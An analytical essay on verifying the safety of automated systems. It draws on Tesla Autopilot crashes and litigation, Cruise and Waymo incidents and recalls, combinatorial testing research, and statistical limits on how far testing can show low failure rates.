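On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour (119 km/h), killing its driver, Joshua Brown. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of features that steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. The car's emergency brake didn't activate.

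The road had intersections, and Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot in those conditions. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) reports that the software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles per hour. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes the system was on.

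Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that Autopilot had "worked as designed", but that it was designed for limited tasks in a limited range of environments. Meeting the specification wasn't enough, because people needed a car that didn't steer itself for long stretches on roads where it couldn't reliably detect crossing traffic. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It lists Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let him disengage for so long and use Autopilot in ways the maker had warned against.

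The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards that confine driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Sumwalt thought GPS maps could do this. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* says Tesla instead shortened the time before the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel, and made the timing depend partly on the type of road. Tesla told the NTSB that limits on operating conditions didn't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

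Tesla was right that the driver remains responsible for the car. But Autopilot, which requires her supervision, also makes it easier for her to stop supervising, and a warning does little to prevent that. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died when the car, on Autopilot, drove under a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, had concluded that the controls on Autopilot's steering feature might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall was a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks on drivers who used the feature away from motorways, and suspensions from the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update didn't confine the feature to the roads it was designed for. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update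 was adequate, because updated cars had kept crashing.

### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025, a jury considered the missing limit in a case over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S there with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring Dillon Angulo. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

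The plaintiffs said the car was defective because it lacked a camera to check that the driver was watching, automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, and geofencing that would have made Autopilot unavailable on that road. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues for Tesla that none of these was customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected them. The Chamber adds that braking for objects beside the road would have caused more false stops, and that McGee was overriding Autopilot by pressing the accelerator.

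The argument about custom is weak ethically, whatever its merits in Florida law. The NTSB asked for the first of these safeguards in 2017, and in the same year General Motors began selling a system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to monitor the driver. The argument about false stops is stronger, since extra braking can kill people in the car behind, but it doesn't apply to geofencing.

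The accelerator is Tesla's best argument. If Autopilot had been unavailable, McGee might have kept his eyes on the road because he was plainly driving, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. Nobody can know, so a one-third share for Tesla seems reasonable.

The appeal is still pending. The plaintiffs say McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*), while Tesla blames his recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the lack of any performance standard for partial automation or driver monitoring among the recurring problems in the agency's investigations.

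Geofencing limits the automation but not the driver. In a later crash in Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If a maker removed the override, a driver couldn't accelerate out of the way of a lorry when the software was wrong.

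### Cruise, and "when in doubt, stop"

When a driverless car can no longer perform its intended function safely, there is no driver to take over, so safety depends on the system's fallback behavior. The obvious fallback is to stop.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

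Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after that kind of collision because a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were in a similar case.

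A rule of "when in doubt, stop" would have spared the woman the second set of injuries only if the system had registered doubt, but the software had settled on a wrong classification of the collision. A safer rule would keep the car still after any contact that might involve a person, whether or not the software registers doubt, until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. That might block a lane for ten minutes after a minor scrape, but the delay is worth accepting to avoid an injury like this one.

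Stopping is the wrong response in some other situations, and the machinery regulation allows for this. An emergency stop must halt the danger "without creating additional risks", and makers can leave it out if it wouldn't lessen the risk.

| Situation | Problem with stopping at once | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The car may have hit a person | Blocks the lane, which is acceptable | Stay still, switch on the hazard lights and call for help |
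| A sensor fails on a motorway | Traffic behind may hit the car | Slow down gradually and stop on the hard shoulder |
| A sensor fails on a level crossing | A train may hit the car | Clear the rails, then stop |
| A power cut turns off the traffic lights | Many cars block junctions together | Treat each junction as an all-way stop and proceed slowly |

The last row resembles an incident in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat dark traffic lights as all-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. When a power cut turned off lights across the city, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for one car, but nobody seems to have planned adequately for hundreds waiting at once.

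### The objection from resilience engineering

David Woods, one of the founders of resilience engineering, studies how hospitals, control rooms and other complex systems cope with surprises. He argues that events will eventually push every system past its limits, and that a system built only to perform well within those limits tends to collapse suddenly at the edge, a weakness he calls brittleness. In his account, such systems are saved by a capacity to stretch, which often comes from people doing things that nobody planned. A rule that a product must do "no more" than it was designed to do seems to remove that capacity on purpose.

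Imagine that a driverless car turns into a country lane at night and finds an injured cyclist lying in the road. Its specification treats her as an obstacle, so it stops at a safe distance and waits for her to move. She calls out, but the car has no function that responds to voices outside. After ten minutes it reverses and takes another route. It has kept to its speed limits, operating conditions and movement space, but it has left her lying injured in the road. Almost any human driver would have called an ambulance and parked to shield her from other traffic.

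The first reply is that this car was badly designed. A driverless car will sooner or later meet someone lying injured in the road, so responding to her needs is part of the desired behaviour. The designers should have written a fallback for her. Without improvising, the software could keep the car still with its lights on and connect her to a remote operator, who could send an ambulance and tell the crew where she is.

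Designers can also have a system restrict itself gradually as it nears the edge of its scope. A car can slow down as fog shortens its detection range, rather than driving normally until the fog is too thick and then stopping. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, and ignoring delays, it can stop within 40 metres from 91 km/h, within 20 metres from 64 km/h, and within 10 metres from 46 km/h. The car must still stop if the fog gets too thick, but by then it is moving slowly and has time to find somewhere to pull in.

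No list of fallbacks is complete, and Woods could rightly object that the next surprise won't be an injured cyclist or fog. This is a good reason to put people at the end of the list, with the authority to do something the designers never thought of, but not to let a learned component invent its own manoeuvres. The component is least reliable in the unfamiliar situations that call for invention.

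The design also has to account for the people at the end of the list. Boeing counted on pilots to respond to MCAS within four seconds, and Uber counted on an operator who was looking at her phone. A remote operator needs a clear picture of the scene, enough time to understand it, and few enough other cars to watch. Until the remote operator responds, the car has to be in a state where waiting is safe, and its designers have to specify and test that state as carefully as they test the driving.

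## Why narrower systems are easier to check

The designers of a driverless car can't list every situation it will meet. Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) try to explain why in *Exponential Contingency Explosion*. They measure a system's complexity by the number of sensors it has and the number of environments it works in, not by how hard it is to build. They assume that every component works perfectly and ask how the finished design could still go wrong.

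### Counting the situations

The paper's example is a washing machine with two sensors. One detects whether the load is light or heavy, and the other whether the water is fairly clear or dirty. That makes four combinations, which the paper calls contingencies. A tester gives the machine a 1 for each combination it handles well and a 0 for each one it doesn't. There are 2⁴, or 16, possible sets of marks, and only one is all 1s.

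Suppose a system has A sensors with s possible readings each, and E environmental factors with t possible values each. The number of contingencies is

X = s^A × t^E.

If a tester can give C different marks, the number of possible sets of marks is

Y = C^X.

Each extra sensor multiplies X by s, and each extra environmental factor multiplies it by t. If the washing machine also has to work in cold, medium and hot rooms, X rises from 4 to 12 and Y from 16 to 4,096. Y soon becomes very large, but X matters more because a tester only has to check one machine in X situations, not the others that someone might have built.

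With yes-or-no conditions, X doubles every time someone adds one.

| Conditions | Combinations | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |

Testing every possible input is far harder with pictures. Haug and colleagues treat each pixel in a 100 by 100 colour picture as a sensor with 256 × 3 = 768 readings, which gives about 10²⁸⁸⁵⁴ possible pictures. That is too low, because the three colours vary independently. Each pixel has 256³ possible values, so there are about 10⁷²²⁴⁷ possible pictures. Either number is too large to test, so the error doesn't affect their conclusion.

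### Separate tasks and interacting ones

Haug and colleagues call a system conjunctive if its response depends on combinations of sensor readings, and disjunctive if each reading has its own independent effect. In a purely disjunctive system, a tester can check each sensor separately, so the sensors contribute only as many contingencies as the number of sensors times the number of possible readings per sensor. Thirty yes-or-no sensors then need 60 checks, instead of about a billion to cover every combination.

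If a system does three separate tasks, each with ten yes-or-no conditions, the tester has 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 combinations to try. At one a second, that takes 51 minutes. If all thirty conditions can affect one another, there are 2³⁰ combinations, and testing them at the same rate takes 34 years. Most products fall somewhere between these two cases.

In his book on lethal AI, Marks uses this arithmetic to argue that a weapon with several missions should combine its subtasks disjunctively. He cites the US Navy's Aegis system as a model, because its human operators choose from a large set of narrow actions.

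Separating the tasks reduces testing only if they are also separate in use. Haug and colleagues concede that environmental factors still multiply the total in a disjunctive design. If five more yes-or-no factors, such as rain and darkness, can affect all three tasks, the total rises from 3,072 to 98,304. They also accept that someone must still examine how the separately tested parts perform together.

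Narrower systems are easier to check because functions that pass their own tests can still fail when they act together. Suppose a car's tyres can supply 8 metres per second squared of acceleration in any direction. The emergency brake needs all of it, and the lane-keeping system needs up to 4 sideways. Each system passes its own tests, but if both act at once on a bend, they can need √(8² + 4²), or about 8.9, and the car slides.

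Aegis partly solves the problem of environments. When a ship arrives somewhere new, its crew can test the weapon's settings there while a hardware cutout prevents any missile from firing, so they have to check only the environment they are in. But when people choose the action, they also have to handle the interactions. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the system's data had been accurate and that the crew had misread it.

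### The argument for narrow scope

Together, the paper and Marks's book suggest this argument:

1. The situations a system can meet multiply as engineers add sensors and environments.
2. Checking can't keep pace.
3. A situation that nobody has checked may lead to harm.
4. So engineers should keep the system's scope narrow.

The multiplication is correct, but the number of contingencies is a poor measure of danger. A second angle-of-attack reading would have doubled the count for MCAS and made the 737 MAX much safer. Marks cites the land mine as a weapon that is easy to test because it is simple, but its simplicity also makes it indiscriminate. "Narrow" should therefore describe the situations in which people use a product, not the number of its sensors.

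Many combinations are also equivalent. If a car is parked with its engine off, the weather makes no difference to its emergency brake, so one test can replace many. Haug and colleagues recognise this. An expert who knows the worst detergent for a washing machine can skip the others, and a picture of random static is useless for testing a classifier that tells dogs from wolves. In Mind Matters' *Iron Law of Complexity*, Haug says that testing every possible image would probably be unwise.

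It is harder to establish which inputs are equivalent for a learned component. An engineer would expect a dog on grass and the same dog on snow to be equivalent, but the wolf classifier that relied on snow treated them differently.

### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

The claim that checking can't keep pace assumes that a tester must try every combination. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) looked at how many conditions had to coincide for software to fail. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software.

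One of those studies covered 342 software recalls of medical devices, but only 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws in those 109, and no flaw needed more than four conditions to trigger it. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six.

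*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a typical two-condition fault, in which a device failed when its altitude adjustment was at zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who varied one setting at a time could easily miss this fault.

Testing becomes much more manageable if failures need only a few conditions. In a system with 30 yes-or-no conditions, each test covers one pattern in each of the 27,405 possible groups of four conditions. Each group has 16 possible patterns, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests, and in practice several times that. Groups of six need at least 64 tests, and realistically might need hundreds. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of conditions, so going from 30 conditions to 60 adds relatively few.

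This is strong evidence that exponential growth does not make ordinary software uncheckable, but it has limits. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. The method also needs a small set of values for each condition, so testers must divide a continuous quantity such as speed into ranges and assume that the software treats all values in a range alike. The error reports may also undercount complicated faults, because a failure that needs ten conditions will rarely occur and is hard to diagnose when it does. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this testing "effectively exhaustive" but says it is not guaranteed to find every defect.

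The studies also can't help with a condition nobody has listed. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss of Ariane 5 as a failure with a single trigger, a horizontal velocity greater than Ariane 4's, but nobody had listed that velocity as a condition to test.

Haug and colleagues' own examples are similar. They class three of their six as "overlooked knowns", things the designers should obviously have thought of. In one, IBM's Watson repeated an answer on a quiz show just after the host had told another contestant that it was wrong. In another, self-driving cars mistook plastic bags for rocks or deer. The third is the Uber crash. To catch any of these problems, someone only had to think of the situation, not run an astronomical number of tests.

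A person who knows a narrow field well has a fair chance of thinking of everything important in it, but nobody knows all the fields in which a broad system might work. This is a better reason for narrow scope than the size of X.

Simulation can find some cases that people overlook. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic instead of running a fixed list of scenarios. In about 6,000 runs, the planning software from Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave the software correct information about every surrounding object, so the test couldn't expose errors in perception.

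Whether a system can do harm in a situation nobody has checked depends on what the system is able to do. If a runtime monitor can always stop a car in time, engineers can check the monitor and its assumptions, which is a much smaller job than checking the car's neural network. Engineers can therefore sometimes limit a system's power to do harm instead of narrowing its scope.

### Narrow tasks and broad training

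A component with a narrow task can still benefit from varied training. Training the wolf classifier on pictures of wolves on grass and dogs in snow would have made its shortcut useless, and the experimental runway network did better at night after more varied training.

A sensible engineer might therefore train a pedestrian detector on streets from all over the world but approve it only for the roads of one city. She has to justify the approval, which can stay narrow however varied the training was. But one small runway network doesn't prove that broader training always helps, and broader training may give a component abilities that nobody asked for.

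### What Waymo's record does to the argument

In his book, Marks uses driverless cars to show that nobody can anticipate every contingency. He predicts that there will always be situations in which these cars kill people. He suggests that people might adopt them once they kill significantly fewer people than human drivers do, and he doesn't conclude that governments should ban them.

The best evidence since then comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rate with the average for human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77) and 95 per cent fewer that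 caused serious injury or death (about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected at the human rate).

These are the company's own calculations, although they use crash reports that the regulator requires, and Waymo publishes the data. An older, peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), used the same general method on 56.7 million miles. Its main result was an 85 per cent reduction in suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's involvement in crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

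The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a system could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo says that a separate insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 90 per cent fewer injury claims even compared with recent cars. Driverless taxis are also sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang finds that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explains about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent, and airbags work whether or not anyone is inside. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

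The figures cover surface streets but leave out freeways and snowy cities, and these omissions matter more for Marks's argument. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, so it can't yet show that it meets the standard in Marks's book.

A task with too many situations to check can still be safe enough to automate. City driving has far more situations than anyone could test, yet Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile there than human drivers do.

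However, a good average doesn't ensure that the cars do what their designers intended. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they could pass stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing. Most of the known violations happened after the company said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator has opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. Everyone who designs a car for American roads knows about school buses, so an exponential number of contingencies doesn't explain this problem.

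Waymo's other recalls in 2026 fit Kuhn's finding that failures usually need only a few conditions. One involved standing water on faster roads, where a car might slow down but fail to stop. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes another, issued after cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times. In principle, testing every pair of conditions would have covered "freeway" with "closed lane". But "closed lane" is a single test condition that covers a very large set of camera images. Road crews can close a lane with cones, flares, signs or a moving line of police cars, and a car that recognises one arrangement may miss another.

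The order of events can matter too. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the company's account of a crash in May 2026. A police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A test with the officer hidden from the start would not have shown whether the car stayed stopped after losing sight of the officer.

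Waymo responded to several of these problems by narrowing where and when its cars could drive. On the day a car entered the flooded road, the company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It restricted freeway driving in the spring because of the construction zones, but more cars entered closed lanes in October and November. California then barred its cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped driving on them throughout the United States, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports. Its cars could still drive on the city streets where it had built its safety record.

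## What testing and proof can show

A safety record such as Waymo's amounts to a very long test. A single test can show that a car is able to stop for a pedestrian, but no finite number of tests can show that it never stops for anything it shouldn't, because it might still brake for the next plastic bag. Testing is therefore much better at showing that a system does "what it was designed to do", the first half of Marks's principle, than at showing that it does "no more", which requires all other behaviour to be absent.

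Testers can't prove an absence this way, but they can put a limit on how often an unwanted behaviour occurs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run without a failure is unlikely if p is high, so testers look for the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

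(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs n trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the engineer can claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 of every 100 such test series would include a failure. If the system fails once during the trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

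Testers must do this calculation twice for an automatic emergency brake. To show that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, they need 30,000 emergencies without a miss, which they could stage or simulate. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) gives much the same standard, one failure in 10,000 demands, as the usual target for a nuclear reactor's main protection system.

False stops are harder to limit, because they can happen at any moment of any journey. To show that the brake makes fewer than one in 10 million kilometres, testers must drive 30 million kilometres without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take about eight months to cover that distance. If the maker sells two million cars that each cover 15,000 kilometres a year, that rate still allows 3,000 false stops a year.

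### Road deaths

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

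That is the minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. The other questions Kalra and Paddock considered need much longer tests.

| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
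| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a reduction of only 5 per cent in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers also changes while the test is running. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, close to the minimum of 275 million, but their record includes deaths. An Arizona news report, *Data*, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the figure for human drivers also includes deaths regardless of blame. With one death, the minimum rises to about 435 million miles.

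Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of a hundred test cars. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars, which drove 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in under a year and a half, but 11 billion would still take 55 years. Waymo also collects these miles by carrying passengers on public roads, whereas Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a company could show before it released the cars. They concluded that test-driving alone wouldn't be enough, so they recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

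### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter target. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of all aircraft of that type. Rushby explains how this requirement translates into a maximum failure rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each must happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

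For a target of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a target ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The average wait for one failure would then be 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000.

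Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need about 16 months of testing instead of 1.14 million years, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

### What the calculation assumes

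The rule of three assumes that testers draw their trials from the same conditions in which people will use the system. The Ariane 5 project relied on a good record from a slower rocket, so its evidence came from flights unlike its own. Waymo's comparison covers city streets where it almost never snows, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison can't fully account for differences such as the time of day. A good average over several cities also may not hold in each of them. Clubic reports that the insurance researchers found a much lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers overall, but a rate 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure could easily be due to chance if Waymo had driven little there.

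The system also has to stay the same for its record to count. Waymo's total goes back to 2019, and the company has changed its software many times since then, so no single version has driven close to 271 million miles. Strictly, each update resets the count to zero, which is too harsh for a small repair that leaves most of the software unchanged. But engineers can justify keeping the old record only by explaining what the repair could affect. When Boeing extended MCAS, it mistakenly thought it didn't need to revise its safety assessment.

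Some statisticians try to account for repairs with reliability growth models. They record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after six. To reach their target failure rate, programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

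Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. In a simulator they know where the pedestrian is, but on the road a car may fail to detect a pedestrian without anyone finding out, because she stepped back in time. Rushby notes that because failures can go unnoticed, a longer run of passes can reasonably make an engineer trust the person or program marking the tests less, instead of trusting the system more, depending on what she believed beforehand.

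### Several versions instead of one

Engineers might hope to avoid the long tests by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the computer take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers would then need only a feasible amount of testing to establish each version's failure rate, and could calculate the much lower joint rate by multiplication.

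The weak point is the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. People working from the same specification find the same parts difficult and make similar mistakes there.

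A long test may not expose the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. Neural networks trained on the same pictures are at least as likely to share weaknesses, because their training data has the same gaps.

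### What "beyond a reasonable doubt" would require

The calculation is one way to put numbers on Marks's two legal standards. In a civil court, "preponderance of evidence" means more likely true than not, which we might translate as 50 per cent confidence. Showing with that confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher than the human rate takes about 64 million miles without a death. At 95 per cent confidence it takes 275 million miles, and at 99 per cent about 422 million. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent for vehicle components, so Marks's weaker standard is already used for parts that can kill people if they fail.

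A juror's certainty translates only loosely into a confidence level. The juror judges how likely it is that the defendant committed the crime, whereas a confidence level describes how often a test would catch a system that is worse than claimed. An engineer who has seen the design may reasonably be more sure of the system, or less sure, than she would be from the test alone.

Marks's "beyond a reasonable doubt" also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. A jury decides whether one thing happened, but a car "operates as intended" on most journeys and not on others. A regulator using his standard has to choose how much doubt to tolerate and how many deaths, such as 95 per cent confidence that the death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. Choosing the death rate involves the kind of judgement about whose risk counts that Marks wanted to keep out of the laboratory.

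At aviation's target, lowering the required confidence from 95 to 50 per cent shortens the test from 340,000 years to 79,000, which is still far too long to run. Rushby thinks nobody can accurately predict or measure software failure rates below about one in a thousand. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli call this "a terrible bind", because engineers must either accept a less demanding target or stop claiming that experiments have shown they met the original one.

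Demanding too much proof can also do harm. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can fail to recognise a car that is safer than human drivers, and people will go on dying in ordinary crashes while the car waits for approval.

### Coverage for neural networks

Failure rates are measured without looking inside the system. Structural coverage shows engineers how much of the code their tests have run, which is useful for ordinary software but nearly useless for a neural network, because a single input can run all of the code. Dmitriev and colleagues propose a route to approval at level D, where DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage. That may be acceptable for a function whose failure has only minor effects, but a brake needs stronger evidence.

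In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a replacement called neuron coverage. Each unit, or neuron, in a network outputs a number, and testers count a neuron as covered once a test pushes its output above a chosen threshold. They hoped that tests that activated more neurons would find more faults.

In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests that raised neuron coverage. These tests found fewer faults, looked less like natural inputs and skewed the network's answers towards some classes. A team that used neuron coverage as a target would therefore have ended up with worse tests.

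A reviewer can read a line of code that hasn't run and ask which requirement it serves. The analogy with code fails for a neuron that hasn't activated, because there is nothing for her to read and the neuron probably serves no single requirement. Neurons also work in combination. Two tests might be enough to see each of ten neurons both on and off, but together the ten have 1,024 possible on-off patterns. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, says that there are still no good measures of whether a neural network has been tested enough.

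### Covering the operating conditions

Engineers can instead measure how much of the operational design domain their tests have reached. EASA wants applicants to show that test data cover the whole domain but hasn't fixed how. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose this method:

1. Combine closely related conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain.
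2. Work out how the remaining conditions depend on one another, from physics if possible and otherwise from data.
3. Remove combinations that can't happen or don't matter to safety.
4. Divide each condition's range into steps, with smaller steps where safety depends on it more.
5. Find the combinations that no test has reached, create tests for them, and repeat until none are left.

Researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Five conditions describe each encounter.

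| Condition | Range | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative height | 1,500 feet either way | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 3,200 feet per minute either way | 32 |
| Intruder's rate of climb or descent | 3,200 feet per minute either way | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine kinds | 9 |

Multiplying the steps gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues considered only intruders in level flight and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft couldn't get dangerously close in the time left. With ten seconds left, for example, the pilot can close a gap of at most 533 feet. The danger zone is 100 feet, so an intruder more than 633 feet above or below can't enter it. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which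 left 76,416 combinations.

The existing database had 1.97 million entries, but they reached only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. They also reached 4,454 combinations that the method had removed because they supposedly didn't matter, which was more than two thirds of all the combinations reached. Nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind, so these figures aren't a judgement on VerticalCAS. They do show that the number of tests is a poor guide to what the tests cover. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can act on.

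The reductions are somewhat suspect because most of the decrease comes from assuming that the intruder flies level. Allowing it to climb and descend would multiply the 192,000 combinations by 32, to more than six million.

Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is a worse problem for testing the "and no more" requirement. Suppose the pilot is 500 feet below the intruder and descending, with 40 seconds to go. She is safe if the system issues no advice. A mistaken instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute would bring her to the intruder's height about 20 seconds after she starts climbing. Stefani and colleagues call such encounters non-critical, which is true if the system behaves properly, but these are the cases in which a tester would look for unnecessary advice.

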